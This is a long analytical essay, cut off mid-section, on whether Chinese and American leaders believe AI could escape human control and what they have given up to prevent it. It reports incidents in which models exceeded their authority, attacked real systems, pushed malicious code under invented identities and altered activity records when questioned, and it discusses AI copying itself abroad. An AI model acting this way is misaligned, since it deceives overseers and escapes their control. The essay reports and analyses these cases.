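Xi discussed AI with the Politburo on April 25, 2025. According to the official readout, he said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. A later essay, in an unofficial translation by Cowhig (2026), also quotes him as wanting China to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI.

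A Chinese leader's use of the word "controllable" doesn't necessarily show an understanding of the risk of losing control of AI. Chinese technology policy has long used "secure and controllable" for equipment that foreign suppliers can't cut off or tamper with. A leader could want controllable AI in that sense without having thought about a model that resists being switched off.

Xi was clearer on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first appearance at the conference, which China has hosted since 2018 (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). In the official English text, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

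The word "human" makes the supply-chain meaning unlikely, but the same sentence also mentions preventing "abuses and malicious use", and Xi had just called AI a "trusted tool". Both phrases suggest that the danger comes from the people who use AI. But he also mentioned AI's "inherent" risks and began by asking how people should get along with "thinking machines", which suggests he may see a danger in AI itself.

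Two days later, Xinhua's Chinese-language commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quoted Xi as wanting timely improvements to measures against *shikong* (失控), the ordinary Chinese word for loss of control. The commentary gives no date or place for the remark. *Shikong* can also describe a skidding car, but it fits a runaway AI system better than a chatbot that expresses banned opinions.

"Human control" can also mean keeping people in charge of weapons. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, told the UN Security Council that AI must remain under human control and that countries must prevent weapons that operate without human intervention. CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports his remarks second-hand, from a Turkish news agency. After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding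 about military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Xi's own words in Shenzhen were broader. He wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks in general and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese readout quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he had said much the same at the White House on September 24. He probably takes the subject seriously, since he raised it at two summits in a row. But none of these remarks describes a system that acts against the people who built it, so Xi passes the first test only on a generous reading.

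### Officials who describe the danger, and one who doesn't

Chinese technical documents are more explicit about loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Xi's talk of "inherent" and "secondary" risks seems to borrow from the revision, which classifies risks in similar terms.

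The framework that mentions the danger isn't binding, though, and the national standard that companies rely on to get their chatbots accepted doesn't mention the danger.

Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at the AI institute of CAICT, a government research body, gave the plainest recent account of the risk in an October 2026 commentary in Chinese for a Xinhua newspaper. She wrote that AI risk was spreading from harmful words to unauthorized actions. Her examples resemble that summer's incidents abroad. In one, a model's reasoning raised the possibility that its target was a real system, but the model treated this as part of the test and continued. In another, a model used invented identities to push malicious code into a real software project, then altered its activity records when people questioned it.

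In its own tests, CAICT found that some frontier models would exceed their authority and attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu argued that training encourages models to exploit loopholes when it rewards them for finishing tasks and puts too little weight on how they do it. She also wrote that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting it. She didn't think the test results showed that AI was generally out of control or that the models were conscious.

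Hu is a specialist, several levels below the leadership. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is much closer to it, and his essay of September 13, 2026, takes a different view of the danger. The Hong Kong news service etnet summarizes his six risks in Chinese:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and threaten the party's rule.
2. AI makes hacking cheaper and faster. Chen's examples are Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
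3. Secrets leak, partly because Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI services.
4. Countries that are ahead use technology controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data worsen social bias, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for automated decisions.
6. AI transforms warfare.

In most of these, AI is dangerous because an enemy has it. The fifth comes closest to loss of control, but it is about blame and bias. By the time the essay appeared online, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests. Chen may not have known that when he wrote the essay, since it also ran in the magazine's August issue.

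*China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, calls the essay one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. The essay is revealing because Chen was writing in a domestic magazine published by the CAC and had no foreign audience to reassure. But his ministry hunts spies, so he would emphasize foreign enemies whatever else he feared.

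### Who explains it to them

China's leaders hear about AI from scientists, some of whom fear loss of control. In 2023, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined the Western researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning about extreme AI risks. Another signatory, Xue Lan, is also at Tsinghua and heads an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction.

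These scientists have unusual standing. Xi wrote Yao a friendly letter in June 2024, though it was about Yao's teaching and research rather than AI risk. The Politburo also invites experts to lecture at its study sessions, and Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher from Xi'an, gave the lecture at the April 2025 session.

In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Its members include CAICT and Tsinghua. Researchers writing for Carnegie that year found that it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and did not yet seem to be a large testing agency like the British institute.

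Scientists may have persuaded the politicians. Senior academics began to discuss loss of control around 2022, the framework named it in 2024, and Xi was talking about human control by 2026. But Chinese leaders could also have learned of the risk by reading about events in the same period, including the release of ChatGPT, the AI safety summits held by foreign governments, and the break-in at Hugging Face by American agents.

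Leaders also hear from people who want AI used everywhere. Colville writes in *Is Chinese AI Now Safer Than US AI?* that CAICT helps shape policy for the AI+ campaign, so the institute that tests models for dangerous behavior also helps the government spread them. This dual role could be useful if its researchers insist on safeguards before a ministry installs an agent, but it could also make them reluctant to recommend a long delay.

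### A fast horse

The second test is whether leaders think rushing AI development makes loss of control more likely. In his Shanghai speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The Xinhua commentary argues for better safeguards after noting how quickly AI is advancing, which suggests that rapid progress calls for more precaution. But neither text suggests slowing AI development.

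Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. This is close to the control trade-off, though Ding values brakes because they let the driver go fast. A 2024 party study guide, as translated by The Economist, told officials to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety. The guide comes closest of these texts to passing the second test, and The Economist reported that Xi was said to have edited it.

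Policy since then has favored speed. In its AI+ plan of August 2025, the State Council aimed for more than 70 percent adoption within about two years across six broad areas, from industry to government. Colville notes that regulation and safety came last among the plan's supporting measures. A Beijing newspaper published a cartoon telling young readers that using AI every day wasn't overdependence.

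The campaign seems to be working. Chen said China had over 500 million users as of June 2026, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Officials say the amount of text and other data AI models process daily in China has risen more than a thousandfold in two years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026).

A government can spread existing models while being careful about developing more advanced ones, but widespread use makes human control harder. Once hospitals and power companies depend on a system, shutting it down disrupts essential services, so officials will want to be very sure that something is wrong before they do it.

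On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for the AI industry to pace itself, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about such calls. He said "fear-mongering" would only hamper AI governance, in Xinhua's English wording (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). His response looks at first like a plain refusal to slow down.

Guo's original Chinese, quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), is more ambiguous. It means something like "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which could equally refer to stories about dangerous machines or about a dangerous China. Amodei had warned of both. In his essay, he said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*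 (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Beijing would naturally reject a slowdown that came with an American plan to stay ahead, so its answer is poor evidence of how it would treat a slowdown on equal terms. But Guo didn't offer to consider one on equal terms, and he called for all parties to promote AI's development.

### Would the party allow a machine it can't control?

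Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the Communist Party's own interests should make it cautious. The party has spent decades making sure that no company, church or general can challenge it, and a superintelligence that nobody could control would be a greater threat to its power than any of them. Once party leaders understand this, they should forbid anyone in China to build one, even if they care nothing for the rest of humanity and don't trust the United States. Tegmark expects the American government to reach the same conclusion about its own companies.

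Elon Musk says he warned senior Chinese leaders that a superintelligence built in China could end up running the country instead of the Communist Party, and that they seemed to understand. He described the meetings in July 2023, in a public online conversation with two members of Congress, after visiting China that spring.

Musk's story is one man's account of private meetings, and he had reason to speak well of his hosts because his car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai. The meetings probably didn't prompt the Interim Measures, which came out that July. The CAC had published its draft in April, before Musk's trip, and the final version was softer.

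The argument is good up to a point. Leaders who believe a system would take power from them need no other reason to see that it isn't worth having, so they pass the third test. But they might not recognize such a system in time.

The party's fear of free speech doesn't help it much in understanding the risk of losing control of AI. When a chatbot says something forbidden, the party worries about what people will do after reading it. It has a century of experience with people, and can arrest an author or close a newspaper. Chen's essay extends this thinking to AI by imagining enemies who use it against China. If the problem is that enemies have powerful AI, the obvious answer is for China to get its own quickly. A leader who worried about an AI's own goals would have a reason to hold back, but Chen's list doesn't include one.

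Military uses add to the pressure. According to the Singaporean Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Chen wrote that whoever can use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He thought AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. China can sincerely oppose weapons that fire without human approval and still want AI that finds targets faster than people can check them.

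The party's success at controlling people could also make it overconfident about controlling AI. Beijing brought Alibaba and Ant Group under control within a couple of years, and officials who watched that happen might assume they can control anything a Chinese company makes. Fear of punishment can keep bad news from reaching senior leaders. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. Out of the same fear, a manager whose AI agents had escaped from a test might well prefer to fix the problem quietly.

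An uncontrollable machine could also emerge without the party deciding to allow it. A company could release a slightly better model every few months, each passing its tests, and nobody would know which was the first that people couldn't stop. Tegmark's argument applies best to a system that everyone already knows is dangerous.

Even a Chinese Communist Party afraid of losing control of AI might race if it thought the United States would build superintelligence regardless. Its desire for control gives it a strong reason to want both countries to stop, and a weaker reason to stop alone.

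### What Beijing has given up

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, argued in 2025 that China was taking AI safety seriously, and noted that the government had included AI in its national emergency plan. Concordia knows the Chinese debate well, but it works with Chinese institutions and depends on their goodwill. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie concluded in 2024 that views among China's elite were changing quickly, but was less sure how much policy would change as a result.

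Sheehan's caution still seems right. The fourth test is about what leaders give up to preserve human control. An emergency plan is useful, but it doesn't require Alibaba or DeepSeek to wait. Companies did withdraw human-like agents when the CAC's rules took effect in July 2026, and they lost customers as a result, but those rules mainly addressed the products' effects on users.

As far as outsiders know, Beijing has never stopped a training run or held back a model for fear that people would lose control of it. This doesn't necessarily mean Chinese leaders are unconcerned. Chinese developers are months behind the frontier, so American companies tend to encounter new dangers first, and no Chinese company has disclosed an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Beijing could also have intervened in private. But if Chinese leaders are as worried as Xi's speeches suggest, they have so far chosen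 precautions that place very little burden on their developers.

Some current proposals would be more burdensome. Chen wants laws on AI research and development as well as its use, mostly for national security reasons. Such laws could cover the internal models that the Interim Measures exempt. Hu acknowledges that China's methods for testing systems during development and monitoring them after release still need work. She wants highly autonomous models to undergo independent tests before release, and again after a major update or when a developer gives them new tools. If the government made these tests compulsory, companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba would have to wait for an outside tester while their foreign rivals carried on.

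## What American leaders have said and done

American leaders disagree about loss of control much more openly than Chinese leaders do. In September 2026, President Trump told an audience in Los Angeles that AI would not take over the world. That same month, the heads of three large AI developers were asking for AI to advance more slowly. Trump has more power to restrain AI than the company heads do, although they know more about it.

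### What the Biden White House feared

Joe Biden's White House worried about both loss of control and China. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him plenty more to worry about. That month, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on certain AI models, defined partly by the dangers they might pose, including evading human control through deception. In January 2025, days before leaving office, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed.

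These officials pass the first test, which is whether a leader believes AI might escape human control. The order is better evidence of this than the story about the film because it is a binding document that addresses the danger. They do less well on the second test because they rarely said that racing made the danger worse, and they were trying to win the race. Their order required developers to tell the government about large training runs but did not require them to delay the runs.

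### Vance's two answers

In February 2025, however, Trump's vice president, J.D. Vance, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

Three months later Vance sounded less sure. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him whether the US government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be enslaved by Chinese-controlled AI. He also said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race with China that, in one version, ends with AI wiping out humanity. So he had at least come across the argument about loss of control and didn't dismiss it, but he seemed to fear a Chinese victory at least as much.

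By September 2026 he was suspicious of the people giving the warnings. He told reporters that there were "obviously risks to AI", but that so many companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

### Trump on the risk

Trump's statements vary more in tone than in substance. In February 2026 he told NBC that AI would bring "tremendous good" and "probably some bad too", as reported in Axios' *From immigration to AI, 5 takeaways from Trump's NBC interview* (2026). In September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also accused AI's critics of playing into the hands of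 people who wanted to stop it, possibly including China.

On September 14, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). In the same post he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, said his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad things, and concluded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News couldn't tell which powers he meant. He may have meant the Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to suspend two of its models.

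The slogan about winning fails the third test, because it leaves out the possibility that an uncontrolled system would be no prize for anyone.

Trump gave his fullest answer in a *60 Minutes* interview with Douthat at the White House on November 6, three days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) describes Trump as surprisingly reflective. Douthat told him that the heads of AI companies spoke of a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Trump replied that China would have AI anyway, according to Smartmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*, a Czech report on the interview. He said he thought the risk was "not nearly as real" as people in the industry claimed, and that the Justice Department was already managing it.

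To show how, Trump told a story about a person who had been reported for "doing something bad with AI". He said officials called this person, who he agreed was the head of one of the big AI companies, and told him to get ready for jail and kiss his wife good night. According to Trump, the man then completely changed what he was doing. Trump wouldn't name him, and Smartmania notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the story.

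Even if the story is entirely true, Trump was imagining a bad person with a powerful tool, not a loss of control over AI itself. China's minister of state security did much the same when he listed the risks of AI. A threat of prison can stop a man who is misusing AI, but it can't stop a system that has copied itself to a server abroad. It is useful against a careless chief executive only while he can still switch his system off.

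Sources disagree about who said in the interview that racing China "makes it worth the risk". Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) attributes the line to Trump, which would mean he recognized the danger and was willing to accept it. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* describes it as something the interviewer asked him. Douthat's next words were "Or you just think the risk is not real?", which sounds like the second half of the same question. Trump answered that people exaggerated the risk. The interview is therefore better evidence that he doubts the danger than that he has weighed it against a Chinese victory.

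He also said he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, provided they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position". But he said China was a year behind, and the rules lawmakers have debated would reduce that lead only slightly.

He added that China "has no guardrails", but the CAC does have controls on chatbots. Those are mostly about politics, so he could still have complained that China has few rules against loss of control, though the same is true of the United States.

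On November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump came a little closer to admitting the danger. In a speech quoted by The Daily Jagran (2026), he called SI, his name for AI, "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He then opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". By "control" he presumably meant regulation, but a government that rules out anything to control AI has few ways to manage its bad elements other than calling chief executives.

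### What his administration has done

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific than Trump. In a speech in New York on November 10, he said he expected American and Chinese officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which is broader than a promise about weapons. He also said that managing the risks would become more necessary as SI advanced, according to the prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

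Bessent passes the first test more easily than Trump, but he didn't say that haste made the danger worse, and his phrase could just mean that people should check AI's advice before acting on it. He was also preparing for a summit, which gave him a reason to sound responsible. The administration had already agreed in September to a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. But The Straits Times adds that Trump was reluctant at that meeting to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

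The fourth test is how much leaders give up to preserve human control, and the administration has given up very little. In early 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency set out to dismiss every federal employee still on probation. Rendall and colleagues note that this removed most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. Many of the experts had only recently joined, so the cuts were probably careless rather than a deliberate attack on safety work. They still left officials with fewer people who could test a dangerous model.

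The June order against Anthropic's models shows that the administration will sometimes inconvenience an AI company. But the order left Anthropic free to build their successors, and the White House accord of September is voluntary. Neither required the administration to give up any of the American lead, which Trump says he cares about most.

### Members of Congress who take it seriously

Some members of Congress have proposed much more. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing program before release. Testers would look for signs that people could lose control of a model, among other dangers. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

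The bill largely meets the fourth test because it would make all the companies wait. It would do less about models they use only internally.

Concern about AI also crosses party lines. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Senator Bernie Sanders both planned to attend a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026, along with lawmakers from both parties. People there had many complaints about AI, including its effect on jobs, so attending doesn't prove that someone fears loss of control. CBS News thought Congress was unlikely to act quickly, as it had passed little significant legislation all year.

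### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Unlike Trump, several heads of AI companies plainly believe in the danger, yet they keep building AI. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei went further on September 12, 2026, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI summarized its three steps:

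1. Developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies.
2. Companies coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate across borders.

Evaluators inside a company could watch how it uses models the public never sees, including in internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They could still fail if the company ignored them or if it alone decided what they saw.

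Coordination is harder because rival companies must agree to it, and American antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to hold back products. They might need the government's approval, which Trump's reaction made less likely. The third step, which TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) describes as coordinated international guardrails, also needs Beijing's agreement. Amodei made that agreement harder to get by also asking Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. Trump rejected guardrails of this sort in Shenzhen.

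The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others, and a company can take it without slowing down. Anthropic did delay its next model in November, by at least six weeks. Amodei clearly passes the first two tests, since his essay's main point is that speed makes the danger worse. He does better than most on the fourth, though Anthropic would give up far more by stopping than by waiting six weeks.

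### How the other company heads responded

Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In May 2025, he had asked the Senate for rules that wouldn't slow his company down. The break-in at Hugging Face may have changed his mind, or made it harder to keep asking for light rules.

Musk posted that "Dario is right". He has been warning about AI for years, but this has not kept him from developing it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. That July he announced xAI, a new company to compete with them.

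Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that a somewhat slower pace would be better, but that it would take coordination. Amodei, on stage with him, blamed foreign competition. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Anthropic didn't mention China a month later when it explained why it had dropped its pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remarks.

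Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the others. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, he implied on September 15 that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

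Zuckerberg is partly right. If every company delayed a model whenever its tests looked bad, nobody would need a joint slowdown. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it would lose less money by holding back a model than OpenAI or Anthropic, which rely on selling theirs. His example also depends on each company judging its own model honestly while its rivals catch up.

### "If we stop, someone else will build it"

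Company heads who warn about AI usually justify building it much as Anthropic justified dropping its pledge. They argue that a company that stopped alone would leave the work to less careful rivals and lose its influence over the rules.

The reason is respectable, but it is also extremely convenient, because it lets a chief executive get rich from a technology that he says might kill everyone. Every chief executive in the race can give the same reason. If four companies are close to the frontier, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, even though any two or three of them could slow the race considerably by stopping together.

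Even one company stopping would make some difference. Its rivals would have less to copy, and its decision would make the news. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax might find it harder to say so if a company worth a trillion dollars closed its best research program out of fear.

People who accept the argument should therefore ask what a company is doing to make other companies stop. Publishing an essay in favor of a slowdown is a start. Lobbying for a law with penalties would be better, because the law would also bind companies that ignored the essay.

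This makes Vance suspicious. Large companies can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor, and the chip controls Amodei wants would hurt his Chinese rivals more than him. But outside evaluators and a slower schedule would burden Anthropic too, and the laws under debate mostly apply to the largest developers. Amodei has also been blunter about his own product than companies usually are. He told CBS that there were "real dangers" and that the industry had lied about the risks for too long.

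### Why the words and the policies don't match

Four explanations could account for the gap between what American leaders say about the danger and what they do about it, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What a leader would do if it were right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They don't believe in the danger | Change course after a convincing demonstration | Private precautions that contradict public dismissals |
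| They think a Chinese victory would be worse | Refuse to slow down alone, but accept a deal that inspectors could check | Selling China the chips it needs |
| They or their allies would lose money | Refuse any expensive delay, even if China stopped too | Giving up a lot of revenue when no law requires it |
| They can't do much alone | Support rules that bind every developer | Failing to use powers they already have |

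Lack of power is a poor explanation for Trump's record, because he boasts of his power over the companies and his officials used it against Anthropic in June. It explains much more about Hawley and Blumenthal, who can introduce a bill but can't pass it by themselves.

Fear of China explains Vance's answer to Douthat in 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. In *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026), NPR correspondent Emily Feng reports that Trump and his advisers make a version of this argument. They say China might promise to hold back, break the promise, and use the time to overtake the United States.

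But Trump has also reversed decisions that would have limited sales of advanced chips to China. As Feng says, it is odd to try to beat China while selling it the hardware it needs to win. November's rule on rented chips tightened the controls again. But if Trump feared Chinese AI above everything else, he would hardly have gone back and forth on the most effective way to slow it.

Trump's conduct fits a financial motive better. Feng estimates investment in data centers at about $1 trillion for this fiscal year. That spending helps support the economy, which Trump cares about a great deal. Huang and the investor David Sacks, two of the people who have influenced him on AI, favor fast development. Huang runs the company that sells the chips, and he flew to Beijing with Trump. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something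 to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

Trump probably does sincerely think people exaggerate the danger, partly because he so often hears from advisers who would lose money if he thought otherwise. That makes his disbelief hard to separate from their commercial interests. The attack on Hugging Face might have shaken his confidence, but two months later he was still talking about a hoax. If he thinks of AI as a tool, he may have seen the attack as just another hacking case.

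Trump's dealings with the new Congress will better show how seriously he takes the danger. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and he has said he would work with them on guardrails. If they send him a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's and he signs it, he takes the danger more seriously than he sounds. If he refuses because of China, they could offer a version that takes effect only when China adopts similar tests, which he should accept if China is his real worry. If he rejects that too, the more likely reason would be money or disbelief in the danger, and records of what his advisers told him would help show which.

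Company heads could remove much of the doubt about whether competition or money keeps them from pausing. Each could publish a promise to halt the company's largest training runs as soon as named rivals did the same, with outside evaluators to confirm it. No company would have to stop unless its rivals did too. Once lawyers had dealt with the antitrust problem, a leader who kept going only because of competitors should be glad to make the promise, while one who kept going for the money would find reasons to wait.

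There is already a little evidence of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models since September, so a company that was waiting for others to go first could have followed. Google kept releasing new models, even though Hassabis had said he would prefer a slower pace. Google's tests may have given it less reason to wait.

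## Whether the two governments could slow down together

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Their governments have agreed to talk about its risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. They haven't agreed to slow AI development, and neither leader appears to have publicly offered to slow down if the other does. A joint slowdown would require both leaders to be willing to do that, and each country would need some way to check what the other was doing.

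### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open a government dialogue on AI, and their governments held the first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In Lima that November, the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports.

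The Lima promise was easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine making that decision. Neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. The promise also restricts only one use of AI, so it does not limit how quickly companies build more capable systems.

On the flight home from his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Four days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue, in a statement carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

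Officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Combining AI with trade brings senior officials to the talks, but it also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes over tariffs and rare earths. Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it might well suspend the AI talks over a similar dispute.

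### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own account of Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed to establish the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
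| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | The same, for AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to set up a communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
| A limit on training | None | None |
| Inspections | None | None |

The two texts agree on almost everything except the name of the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text still called it "artificial intelligence". Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side". The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason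 to be careful when only American officials describe what Xi has agreed to.

Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. Washington had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control. That would put loss of control on the official agenda, but as an emergency to handle rather than something to prevent by slowing down.

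Trump showed little interest in slowing down. Before the meeting, he said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India, which saw no sign of a deal to slow down.

### What Shenzhen added

The official record doesn't support the claim that Trump and Xi agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that day. The Chinese readout, as Global Times relays it, includes Xi's call for closer coordination against AI's safety risks but doesn't mention agreed guardrails. The White House had not published a readout by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

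Trump announced on November 20 that he and Xi were going to put "joint guardrails" in place, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", though in September he had called an AI takeover a hoax. According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors would probably expect a long halt to frontier training to do that.

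The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this to "any military decisions that SI makes" and, later in the same sentence, saying that SI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover even a drone's choice of route, the second only large operations. He also didn't explain what "involved" means. An officer who approved a machine's list of 200 targets in ten minutes would be involved, even though she couldn't have checked them.

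The published accounts of the Chinese readout don't mention this understanding. Xi may well have agreed to it, since China has long argued for human control of weapons, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has described.

Trump and Xi have another chance to reach an agreement at the G20 summit in Miami, which Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) dates to December 14 and 15. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from a German investors' site, cites a South China Morning Post report that AI regulation is on their agenda. The wider summit is less promising. AI is one of its main subjects, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* says the emphasis is on innovation, and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all.

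### What inspectors would count

An agreement to slow down would have to limit something countable, since nobody can count intelligence. The best candidate is computing power, because training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips, which take up space and use electricity.

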